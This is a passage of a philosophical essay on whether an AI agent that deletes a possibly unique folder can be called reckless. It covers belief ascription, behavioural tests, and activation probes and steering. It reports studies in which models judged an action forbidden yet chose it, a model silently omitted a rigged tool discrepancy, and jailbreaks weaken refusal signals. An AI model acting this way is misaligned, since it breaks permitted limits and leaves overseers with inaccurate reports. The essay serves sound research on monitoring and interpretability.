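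| Someone asks whether this could be the only copy | It says yes | Weak support, because the question supplies the idea | Strong evidence against, unless it has a reason to lie |
| Someone offers a bet that this is the only copy | It accepts at long odds and refuses at short ones | Fairly strong support, and a rough estimate of the risk | Evidence against, if it refuses at any odds |

Because a backup takes only a minute, whether an agent makes one is evidence of what it believes about the risk. Spending that minute to protect 200 hours of work is worthwhile whenever the chance of losing the work is above 1 in 12,000, so an agent that believes the chance is near 10% has an overwhelming reason to make the copy. But some agents may copy everything before deleting it, out of habit. Suppose that 80% of agents with the belief would make a backup, and so would 40% of agents without it. Then seeing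 a backup only doubles the odds that the agent has the belief, while seeing none cuts the odds to a third of what they were.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a similar problem with deception. Their example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. They suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. For language models, they recommend testing the model in closely related scenarios designed to change its beliefs. In our case, researchers could edit the file listing to show an identical second folder. An agent that made a backup because it thought the records might be unique should then stop making backups, while one acting from habit would continue.

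The bet can put a number on the belief. Suppose the agent earns points for doing its job well and can stake one point that the folder is the only copy. If it refuses when a win would return 5 points, including the stake, but accepts when a win would return 20, it is behaving as though the chance were between 5% and 20%. This works only if the agent treats points as worth having, which needs a separate test. The agent might also not have considered that the folder could be the only copy until it was offered the bet.

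Asking the model directly has the same drawback. A "yes" shows at most a dispositional belief, and Stephenson's acquittal suggests that this is not enough for recklessness. It is much better evidence that the belief was already affecting what the model did if the model warns of the risk unprompted, or makes a backup except when the listing shows a duplicate.

In version A, where nothing in the agent registers the risk, we should expect the agent not to give a warning or make a backup except from habit, though it might still work out the right answer to a direct question. In version C, where the activations register the risk but the chain of thought doesn't mention it, the agent might pass every test. An interpretationist would then ascribe the belief without looking at the activations, which are separate evidence. In version D, where the agent talks itself into believing that the folder is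 a backup, researchers could run the tests twice, once just after the doubt appears in its reasoning and once just before the deletion. If the agent gives a warning the first time but not the second, the doubt had probably gone by the second test.

The results will rarely be all or nothing, because the software picks the model's words partly at random. If 60 out of 100 restarted copies warn the next agent, it is unclear whether, in the one run that deleted the folder, the model believed there was a risk. I think we should treat that as a borderline case of belief. People can also half-believe something and act on it inconsistently.

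### Whether models have attitudes at all

All of this assumes that a language model can have beliefs. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has championed a rival explanation of its behaviour, in which a language model is a cultural technology that, like a library or a printing press, only passes on what people have written. A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because the original page did, not because the photocopier has any beliefs.

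Lederman and Mahowald defend this view before criticizing it. They argue that even a new sentence can get its meaning from human writing, because its words come from the training text and a model trained on intelligible text reliably produces intelligible text.

A name's reference is harder to explain when the model invents the name. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them under that name. The model described "Marion Starlight", recognisably Robespierre, who wrote a pamphlet criticising the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Presumably nobody had ever called Robespierre that, so the name could not have borrowed its reference from the training text. They also expected models to be able to draw a new picture out of keyboard characters,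 name its parts and describe it using those names.

The simplest explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This would also help predict how it will answer further questions about Starlight. A defender of the library view could attribute the intention instead to the people who rated the model's answers during training, its designers, the user who wrote the prompt, or the reader. Wheeler's *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* favours the designers. Lederman and Mahowald reply that two teams might build the same model, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other as a chatbot, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's text meant anything. They argue against the user on the grounds that a randomly generated prompt could happen to set the same task, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre. They find the appeal to readers the most promising,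 but wonder how it could distinguish a written sentence from the same shapes blown into sand by the wind.

They conclude only that anyone who gives interpretationism some chance of being true should become more confident that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. The size of the increase depends partly on that chance. Suppose you give interpretationism a 30% chance, and the new names raise your probability that models have these attitudes from 50% to 80%, assuming interpretationism is true. Your overall confidence should then rise by about 9 percentage points.

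This does not show that an agent has any particular belief about a folder. The agent's reference to the folder isn't even a case of new reference, because the colleague named the folder and the agent found the name in the listing. But if the library view fails, we have one less reason to reject what the tests suggest.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein look for internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act, not just behaviour that is easy to describe in terms of beliefs. They find strong evidence for the representations but are undecided about the dispositions. In a bargaining game where one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses, one version of ChatGPT tended to make more generous offers if it had already played the second role. Coding agents provide better evidence of stable dispositions, since they break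 a large task into parts, write and test the code, and change their plans when something fails.

Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution about agents. The first is that users set the agents' goals. This seems a minor problem, since employees also work towards goals other people set, and nobody doubts that they have beliefs. The second is that current agents often start each session with no memory of earlier ones, so they don't build up a lasting set of beliefs. That matters little for the folder, because a belief about it only has to last from the listing to the deletion. The third, which comes from the philosopher Raphaël Millière, is more serious. Training may give models shallow habits that depend on the prompt's wording, rather than a coherent set of goals. If so, a backup or a warning could come from one habit and the deletion from another, with no belief connecting them.

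They also suggest that dispositional representations would be stored in a model's weights, the numbers that training sets, and that occurrent ones would appear in its activations. The agent's training presumably told it nothing about this colleague's folder, so on their suggestion any belief it has about the folder must be occurrent. But an occurrent belief, as defined earlier, must also be in use at the moment of action, and a pattern can be present in the activations without being used.

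### Whether belief talk is shorthand

Murray Shanahan does not object to taking the intentional stance. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) points out that we already say that a phone thinks we're in the car park or that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed. This shorthand is harmless because no one takes it literally. But Shanahan worries that language models sound so human that people will forget this is shorthand.

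Suppose Alice asks Bob and a simple chatbot, BOT, which country is south of Rwanda, and both say Burundi. Shanahan thinks Alice can casually say that both knew the answer, even though BOT didn't really know it. The underlying model only computes which words are likely to come next, so ascribing beliefs to it is a category mistake. It does make sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, but a simple system like BOT can't check what it says against anything outside the text.

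This argument applies better to BOT than to the agent with the folder, which can search the server for a second copy. If it finds one, it can stop describing the folder as possibly unique and delete it. If it finds none, it can ask the colleague. The agent can therefore check what it says about the server against the server itself, not just against more text. Shanahan allows for this, since he does not claim that a system based on a language model could never be properly described as having beliefs. When he asks whether a system "really" has beliefs, he means only whether we would still want to use the word once we knew more about how the system works.

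The psychological point behind Shanahan's worry still holds. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recall that people saw understanding in ELIZA, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s, and describe even moving triangles as chasing and fighting each other. They argue that a model's ability to hold a consistent conversation doesn't show that we are right to ascribe a mind to it, and may just strengthen the illusion. So it is better to write down beforehand what the belief and a habit would each predict in every test, and then count the results, than to read the agent's record after the deletion and see how it strikes you.

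In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers says that a system has a "quasi-belief" if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new term and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. If we replace "believes" with "quasi-believes" throughout the argument about the folder, its first premise becomes true more or less by definition, and only the test results remain in dispute. However, this also weakens the conclusion. Someone who thinks that recklessness requires a real belief, and that models have none, could accept the new conclusion and still deny that the agent was reckless, and that objection needs separate treatment.

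### Beliefs that change with the role

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. A small change in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see a single set of beliefs and goals behind that behaviour. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls arguments of this kind the "robustness strategy".

Smith and colleagues describe two ways in which context makes a model's beliefs hard to identify. First, a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts what it wrote in another conversation might be honest both times. Second, models readily play roles. Researchers who want examples of deception often put a model in a fictional scenario that encourages it, and it is unclear whether the model is then trying to deceive anyone or just playing a part.

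Suppose the agent has instructions to play an overconfident administrator who never checks anything. It writes that nobody needs this old junk, and deletes the folder. The role may have changed what the agent believes, in which case it thought the folder was junk and wasn't reckless. Or the role may have changed only what the agent writes. An actor who knows a gun is loaded isn't excused for firing it at somebody just because his character thinks it's unloaded.

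We could try to separate these possibilities by telling restarted copies of the agent that the performance is over and asking them to write a note to the server's owner. If a note warns about the folder, the agent probably kept the belief while playing the part. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the new instruction could itself have changed what the agent believes. Researchers would also have to vary that instruction and check whether the warning depends on what was in the listing.

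One of the two replies Goldstein and Levinstein suggest to the problem of instability is that each session with a model produces a different agent with its own beliefs and desires. The agent that plays chess with you on Tuesday need not share the interests of the one that wrote you a poem on Monday. This reply gives a theory of recklessness nearly all it needs, since the belief and the deletion occur in the same session. But it doesn't help if the results vary with trivial changes in wording. If the agent warns its successor when the user says "free up some space" but not when the user says "clear some space", its behaviour depends on the phrase rather than on the danger to the folder.

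The other reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its statements vary because it doesn't always say what it believes. On this view, unstable answers are evidence of lying. That could be true of some models, and it would be a good reason to rely more on backups than on answers. But anyone could explain away any awkward result in the same way. The hypothesis that the model is lying has to predict something too, for example that the model will admit the risk when the user seems to want bad news.

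Chalmers thinks the instability is less damaging than it looks. In his view, we can interpret a model as having many quasi-beliefs if its behaviour has a consistent core, even if it is too inconsistent on other subjects to have any about them. That seems right, and we apply the same standard to people, who contradict themselves about politics but not about where they live. There is therefore no general answer to whether a given model has beliefs about risk. A model might be consistent about the danger of deleting files but too inconsistent about the danger of mixing medicines to have a belief about it.

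### Thermostats and robot vacuum cleaners

The opposite complaint is that the stance fits too many things. Dennett took it even towards a thermostat. On this view, the thermostat closes a switch because it perceives that the room is below 65 degrees, wants the room to be at 65, and thinks that closing the switch will help. If that counts as belief, then an agent's belief about a folder is not significant. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that theories of this kind ascribe too many mental states to artificial systems. According to *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025), Chalmers himself calls quasi-beliefs "cheap" and accepts that a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, can have them.

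The computer scientist John McCarthy, whom Lederman and Mahowald discuss, thought that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate but not very useful, because we can easily see how a thermostat works. He thought such ascriptions are most useful for machines whose workings we can't easily see. His view explains why engineers talk about an agent's beliefs more than a thermostat's, but it makes belief depend partly on our ignorance, which is hard to reconcile with Dennett's claim that belief is objective.

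Jonathan Bennett gives a better response in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. He describes an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. We can describe all these actions as the animal doing what it thinks will get it food, and no single chemical or mechanical explanation covers just that set. Bennett calls this the unity condition. A thermostat fails it because one simple mechanism accounts for everything that talk of perceiving and wanting was supposed to explain.

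The same condition applies to the folder. A clean-up script might have a rule to skip any folder that somebody has changed in the last 30 days. That rule explains everything the script does, so we don't need to add that it believes people still need recent folders. An agent, however, might warn its successor, make a backup, answer the question correctly and bet sensibly, then stop doing all this when the listing shows a duplicate. These actions are quite different, but they all make sense if the folder might be the only copy. The agent is always computing likely next words, even when it ignores the folder, so that fact doesn't explain why these actions go together.

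A rule simpler than a belief about risk might still explain the agent's behaviour. For example, training might have taught the agent to add a caution whenever the word "only" or "delete" appears. Researchers can test for such rules by changing the words while keeping the facts the same. They can't rule out every rule in advance, but each one they do rule out strengthens the case for ascribing the belief.

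Ascribing beliefs to simple systems is also less of a problem for an account of recklessness than for a general theory of mind. A Roomba may believe there is a chair in front of it, but like the automatic door, it lacks the access that conscious disregard seems to require.

### Who would hold the belief

When we say that "the agent" believed something, "the agent" could mean several things. Shanahan's *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) considers what a chatbot's "I" might refer to, including the trained network, the process running on a computer and a single conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the arguments for each, and Chalmers gives the most detailed account.

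The trained network is the abstract function that training produced. It is the same for every user and does not change during a conversation. Millions of conversations may use it at once, and it plays villains in some and saints in others, so no coherent set of beliefs fits everything it does. It is a particularly bad candidate for holding a belief about one colleague's folder, because it was the same before anybody opened the listing and after the folder had gone.

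The hardware is no better a candidate for recklessness. A company may process one step of a conversation in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, while each machine also works on other people's conversations. One computer might process the file listing and another might produce the delete command. If recklessness requires the same thing to be aware of the risk and to act, neither computer is reckless.

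That leaves what Chalmers calls the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation, wherever the computing happens. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, an online explanation of Chalmers's view, compares it to an Amazon shopping cart, which exists on many machines around the world but still lets you add a book today and buy it tomorrow. The virtual instance both receives the listing and deletes the folder, so it is the most natural thing to call reckless.

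The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that a single mind persists through a conversation with a language model. The model generates each fragment of text in a separate run, and Birch thinks the runs share too little to belong to one mind, since they have only the transcript and similar weights in common. He calls the appearance of a lasting conversational partner the "persisting interlocutor illusion". If he is right, no single mind was aware of the risk and then deleted the folder, so it would be a mistake to call the agent reckless.

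Beckmann and Butlin reply that the runs share much more than the transcript. When a model processes text, it stores some of the results, and later runs retrieve them. They calculate that when Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by today's standards, has processed 100 fragments of text, it draws on 64,000 separate channels of stored information to predict what follows the next one, and each channel carries 128 numbers. A later run can therefore use what an earlier one computed about the folder, even if none of it appears in the text. The size of this flow undermines Birch's claim that only the transcript connects one step to the next, though it does not prove that there is a lasting mind.

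The software may switch models halfway through a job, for example from an expensive model to a cheap one. Chalmers prefers to say that the same individual continues, and calls it a thread, meaning a series of virtual instances that each take over the conversation from the one before. Beckmann and Butlin prefer to say that a new individual begins. Suppose the first model registers the risk and the second deletes the folder. If the first wrote the risk down, as in version B, the second can read it and may well be aware of it. If the risk registered only in the first model's activations, as in version C, that information doesn't reach the second model, which has to work out the danger again from the listing. Even if we call the two models one thread, the second still lacks that information, so it would be wrong to call the deletion reckless just because the thread had registered the risk earlier.

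The last candidate is the character that the model plays. Keeling and Street's *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) uses Dennett's idea of real patterns to argue that characters can have minds. On this view, a character has mental states if ascribing them lets us predict its behaviour efficiently, even if several models take turns producing the character. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) warns against inferring a mind from the word "I". A model can produce the word as part of a fictional role, and the word may refer to the role or the service even if nothing has the mental states in question. So a line such as "I might be deleting the only copy" does not by itself show who, if anyone, believes it.

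The swaggering administrator might believe that the folder is junk while the virtual instance that produces him still carries the information that it could be the only copy. A novelist can write about a careless man who burns down a house without being careless or burning anything, but the instance that read the listing also produced a delete command that runs on a real server. If copies of that instance warn about the folder as soon as they drop the role, the administrator's ignorance is a poor defence.

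## Finding a risk represented inside the model

Besides observing an agent's behaviour, researchers with access to the model can look inside it for evidence of what the agent believed when it deleted a folder. They can record the model's activations and look for a pattern that carries the information "this may be the only copy". If they find one, and it can affect what the model does, the model has an internal representation of the risk. This evidence matters most in version C of the folder example, where the chain of thought deals only with disk space.

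### Probes and interventions

Researchers usually look for a represented risk with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. For the folder, they might write 1,000 file listings, half showing the folder as the only copy and half showing a duplicate. They would run the model on each listing and save the activations from one layer just before the model writes its command. They would then train the probe to sort these activations into the two groups, without giving it the listings. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares this to working out from a brain scan whether somebody believes a claim.

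Many probes use this formula:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations and w is a list of weights, one for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds up the results and the constant b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts this total, z, into p, a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for sole copies and close to 0 for duplicates. For example, in a model with two activations instead of thousands, h = (1.5, 0.5), w = (2, −1) and b = −1 would give a total of 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p would be about 0.82.

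The 82% is the probe's confidence that the listing belongs with the only copies. It is not the model's estimate of the chance of losing the records. A probe could be 99% confident that a model represents a risk as small.

The next step is to test the probe on new cases, because it may have learned something that merely correlates with the risk. For example, listings that include a duplicate are longer, so the probe might be detecting length. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this kind of failure in probes that other researchers had trained to tell true statements from false ones. The probes were impressively accurate on statements without negations, but they had learned something other than truth. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they trained the probes on other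 negated sentences.

Even a probe that finds the right information doesn't show that the model uses it. The sound of a car's engine carries information about how fast the engine is turning, but the car would run just as well if it made no sound.

So researchers also intervene on the activations, which is called steering. They take a direction v in activation space, such as the probe's weights, and replace the activation h with h + αv while the model is running, where α sets the strength of the push. If a push towards "only copy" makes the agent start backing up folders, and an equally strong push in a random direction doesn't, then the pattern probably affects what the agent does. The random push serves as a control because any large enough disturbance can change a model's behaviour.

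### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for treating a representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard by degrees, and the better it meets them, the more sense it makes to call it a belief. They wrote the standards for representations of truth in general, but the standards apply just as well to a specific risk, such as "this action may destroy the only copy".

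Accuracy requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true in cases where we would expect the model to be right. For degrees of belief, Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a scoring rule that rewards reporting your actual probability, such as the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. Small risks make this standard hard to apply. If one in ten such folders is the only copy, a representation that always gives 10% has an average penalty of 0.09, while one that always gives zero has a penalty of 0.10. Accuracy on typical clean-up jobs therefore barely distinguishes a model that represents the risk from one that doesn't. Researchers would need listings in which the chance that a folder is the only copy varies widely.

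Coherence means the readings fit together. If the reading for "this is the only copy" is 10%, the reading for "there is another copy" should be about 90%, and rewording either sentence shouldn't change its reading much. The reading for "this is the only copy and the colleague still needs it" shouldn't be above 10%.

Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects, so that a probe trained on folders also works for overwritten databases and shredded letters. Herrmann and Levinstein regard this requirement as partly practical, and they allow that a model might track the truth piecemeal. I think uniformity matters less for recklessness than the other three requirements do. A man who recognises the danger of fire but not of gas can still be reckless about fire. Similarly, a representation that covers only deleted files would be enough for the folder, although researchers would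 have more difficulty finding and trusting it.

To meet the use requirement, a model must rely on the representation as an agent relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein give the hypothetical example of asking a model what to take out in the rain. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was probably using that representation.

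This test needs adapting for recklessness, because a reckless agent deletes the folder in spite of the risk. Erasing its representation of the risk would therefore leave the deletion unchanged, just as it would if the model had never used the representation. As in the behavioural tests, whether the agent makes backups or gives warnings is more revealing than whether it deletes the folder. Researchers can also increase the level of risk the model represents, since an agent that accepts a 10% risk may well stop at 90%.

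### Dangerous topics and harmful requests

Most research on how models represent harm concerns harm in what the user asks for. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked whether models that refuse harmful requests represent the harm or have only learned when to refuse. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that close the user's turn. The activations grouped instructions by whether they were harmful at the earlier point, and by whether the model was going to refuse at the later one.

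The researchers steered models along the direction from the average harmless instruction to the average harmful one. According to their online summary, also called *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, pushing a harmless instruction along this harmfulness direction made models refuse it, but so did pushing it along a separate "refusal direction". To tell the two apart, the researchers added a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" after a harmless instruction. The models normally answered "No". Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

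This is good evidence that models use the harmfulness signal, because the same push changed both what a model did and how it answered a question about harm. Zhao and colleagues also found that retraining models to accept harmful instructions had little effect on the harmfulness signal, and that some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) worked by weakening the refusal signal instead. A model can thus comply with a request while carrying the information that it is harmful, which looks much like going ahead in spite of that information.

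Some of the other probes may be detecting little more than a dangerous topic. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained 55 probes, one for each subcategory of harm, using ten harmful prompts per subcategory and ten ordinary prompts for comparison. The probes were highly accurate on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. But this comparison can't show whether a probe would distinguish a request to build a bomb from a question about how a bomb disposal team works, since both differ from ordinary prompts. Zhao and colleagues address this problem better, because they found harmless instructions that a model refused even though its activations grouped them with other harmless instructions.

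*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) traces how the signal for a harmful prompt builds up as a model processes it. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B, the signal is close to zero for about the first eight layers, climbs steadily through the middle layers and stays high at the end. Harmless prompts produce no such climb. Three other model families show a similar pattern. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that probes on the same Llama model had F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms, of 99%, 83% and 84% on three collections of harmful and harmless text. The probes give only yes-or-no labels, and the paper notes that real uses may need finer-grained risk scores.

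None of this would help much with the folder example. "Free up some disk space" is an innocent request about an ordinary topic, and a model could correctly represent it as harmless without representing the danger in its own next command.

### Agents and unsafe actions

Two studies from September 2026 come closer, because they deal with actions. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) compared pairs of records of agents using tools. Every message and the final action were identical within a pair, but in one record the description of the tool the agent used lacked some information, which made that use unsafe. The outputs of guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, identified the unsafe record no better than chance. Yet a direction in their activations identified it with up to 94% accuracy, and the figure reached 98% in general-purpose models.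 Accuracy fell to near chance when the same information was missing instead from the description of a tool the agent never used.

That control rules out that the activations merely register missing text. They could still be registering a mismatch between a command and its instructions rather than danger. The models were also reading records of another agent's actions, so the result shows what a model can represent as an observer, but not what it represents when it is about to act.

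Jiao and Anderson also found little sign of a single representation of harm. The direction for unsafe tool use was almost at right angles to the direction for harmful content, and neither worked well in place of the other. They trained a simple probe on six collections of agent records, and it averaged 80.7 out of 100 on new records from the same collections. When they left each collection in turn out of training and tested on it, the average was 62.6. That is rather low uniformity by Herrmann and Levinstein's standard. It fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness directions vary by category of risk.

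*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models, each with between 24 and 32 billion weights, in a simulated workspace with rules about data, access and code. Each scenario came in two forms. In one, the model had to judge whether a proposed action should be allowed or blocked. In the other, it had to choose its own next action from options that included the forbidden one. Sometimes a model correctly judged that an action should be blocked but still preferred it when choosing what to do.

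One explanation would be that the information is lost before the model chooses. To check, the researchers trained a probe only on activations from the judging task, then applied it unchanged to activations from the choosing task, in kinds of scenario that were not in its training data. They also removed giveaway words such as "BLOCK". Given a random forbidden case and a random permitted one, the probe ranked the forbidden case higher with a probability of 0.875 in Qwen3-32B, 0.840 in Gemma3-27B and 0.756 in Mistral Small; chance would be 0.5. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers picked the best layer in each model after seeing the results. Still, the information was clearly there when the models chose.

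The model's internal representation of the risk had surprisingly little influence on its choice. In one test, each model first wrote that the action should be blocked and then chose an action. Just before the verdict, the researchers pushed the activations further towards "BLOCK". In Qwen, this raised the odds of "BLOCK" over "ALLOW" about 65-fold. But in all three models, the effect on the later preference for the forbidden action was indistinguishable from that of a random push. A push aimed directly at the choice of action worked much better.

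I think it would be hasty to conclude that this representation fails the standard of use and so isn't a belief. It did control the model's explicit judgments, and people who knowingly take a risk also have beliefs that don't stop them. The written verdict mattered too. When the researchers swapped in activations from a matching scenario with a different rule, Mistral's preference between actions shifted strongly if the swap changed the verdict and hardly at all if it didn't. They changed the activations at only one point in the text, so the information could also have affected the choice by another route.

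The bigger limitation for our purposes is that Chen and colleagues define a "safe" action as one that complies with the scenario's rules. Breaking a rule can be harmless, and an action that breaks no rule can still be risky. The folder agent's risk was the probability that a deletion would do harm, and nobody had given it a rule against deleting the only copy of something.

### The probability that an act will cause harm

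Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, so a reckless model must represent how likely a particular act is to cause harm. There is almost no direct evidence that models do this. None of the studies above trained a probe to read this probability from an agent's activations, or changed the probability to see whether the agent behaved differently. The studies used yes-or-no labels, and as we saw, a probe's confidence in a yes is not the model's estimate of a risk.

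There is some indirect evidence that models could have such a representation. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) describes a probe that estimates, partway through a model's reasoning, how likely the model is to end up behaving in a certain way. The estimates were inexact but much better than always guessing the average, so activations can carry information about a graded probability. However, this probability concerns the model's own behavior rather than its effects on anyone. An agent's activations might show that it is 95% likely to delete the folder without containing any information about whose records are inside.

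*U-Space* (2026) reports a method for reading several kinds of uncertainty from a model's activations, including uncertainty caused by an ambiguous request. It also reports that steering a model can make it uncertain. The readout shows which kinds of uncertainty are present and how the mix changes as the model reasons, but not how much uncertainty there is. An agent could also be uncertain about what "free up space" means without being uncertain about the folder.

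The best evidence that models have graded beliefs comes from behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) collected many responses from a model about each case and inferred the single underlying belief that best accounted for them. It also asked the model directly for a probability. In the best models, the stated probability recovered over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive power. In weak models, it was a much poorer guide, and the inferred belief was also less coherently related to what the models did. These results make it quite plausible that something inside a capable model represents the probability of harm when the model acts, but they don't show where that representation is or whether the model works out the probability without being asked.

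Researchers could test this directly by varying the evidence in the file listing so that the chance of destroying the only copy was 1%, 10%, 50% or 90%, then training a probe to predict that chance from activations just before the delete command. They would have to vary the size of the loss separately. A 10% chance of losing 200 hours of work and a certainty of losing 20 hours have the same expected loss, so the probe's output would have to differ between them to show that it was tracking probability rather than a general sense of how bad the action was. The researchers could then steer the activations to raise or lower the predicted chance and count how often the agent made a backup.

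### Turning activations into prose

A probe can find only what researchers train it to find. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which introduces a method for describing activations in ordinary English without specifying in advance what to look for. The method starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activations from a single point in the text and writes a short description. The other, the reconstructor, is trained to reproduce the activations from that description alone. Training minimizes the average of ‖h − h′‖², the squared distance between the original activations h and the reconstruction h′.

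The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is one minus that average divided by the average squared distance between h and the mean activations. Always guessing the mean would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. This objective doesn't require readable English, so they first train both copies on summaries of text.

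An autoencoder applied to the folder agent might produce a description like "possibly the only backup, deletion irreversible", but that description could be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model has just processed. When the model read a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The general theme was right more often than the details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring points were more likely to be true. Checking whether the agent had a particular thought about the folder is harder than checking whether a passage mentions a chronicle. The verbalizer, which writes the descriptions, is a capable language model, and it might infer the danger from a description of the listing even if the original model had not.

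In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a false description can still let the reconstructor identify the right activations, which is all the method requires of it. Similarly, the nickname "Lofty" may pick out the right man in a pub even if he is five foot two. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that a description is true, but there are other ways to check one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions and steered the model using the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited versions. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions that rewarded even numbers, and it usually gave an even number when a user asked for an odd one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference, it became much more likely to give an odd number. The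 descriptions had evidently captured something that affected its choice.

The timing of the descriptions also matters. When researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491, Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions referred to deception and incorrectness only when the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. In the folder case, a description of the risk that appeared only after the delete command would not be evidence of conscious disregard.

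The descriptions also don't provide a probability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions reveal a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Mentions of testing became more common when the researchers steered the model towards that suspicion, and tended to become rarer when they made the tests more realistic. But the researchers warn that finding such mentions 20% of the time doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested. Likewise, the frequency of mentions of danger wouldn't show how probable the model considers the danger.

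Later work has made the descriptions more reliable. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final stage of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, which substantially improved accuracy. Extending this stage made the descriptions vague. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead changed the training signal, which slowed the growth of invented content.

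Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the descriptions could show that a misleading hint had caused a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Better training barely changed the results. They suspect that activations carry little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, a description might show that the folder agent represented the risk, but researchers would still have to rerun the agent to learn whether the risk affected what it did.

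In another test, Qwen3-8B had to identify details such as the native language of an essay's writer. Under almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the essay itself. A model can therefore carry information that it can't report when asked, so finding a risk represented in the activations doesn't show that the model has the kind of access to it that conscious disregard seems to require.

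### Knowledge and recklessness in a brain scanner

Nobody has solved these problems for people either. The best-known attempt is *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain* (Vilares, Wesley and colleagues, 2017). The researchers scanned 40 people who were deciding whether to carry a suitcase through a checkpoint in a game. Each time, participants saw between one and five suitcases, exactly one of which held contraband. If they agreed to carry one, it would be chosen at random, so they knew they would be carrying contraband when there was one suitcase, but knew only that there was a 20% chance when there were five. The researchers called the uncertain cases "reckless", although a game with no victims hardly involves an unjustifiable risk.

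They then trained a classifier on the scans, much as one trains a probe. Half of the participants learned how likely a search was before they saw the suitcases. For them, the classifier distinguished one suitcase from five with 71% accuracy. Given a random scan of each kind, it ranked the two correctly with a probability of 0.79. It did not do significantly better than chance at distinguishing one suitcase from two suitcases, when the chance of contraband was 50%. The other participants saw the same suitcases before they learned the risk of a search, and for them the classifier did no better than chance at any level of risk. The researchers suggest that this group may have waited for the rest of the information before working out the risks. If so, people can have the facts in front of them without having put them together yet, which is also the concern about an agent with a file listing.

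Vilares and colleagues caution that their sample was small, that participants were given exact probabilities, and that the same brain activity might appear in situations that have nothing to do with crime. They also point out that the classifier depended on labels that did not come from the scans. They had used common sense to conclude that someone who agrees to carry the only suitcase knows what is in it. Probes also depend on such labels, because someone must first decide in which training cases the model is aware of the risk.

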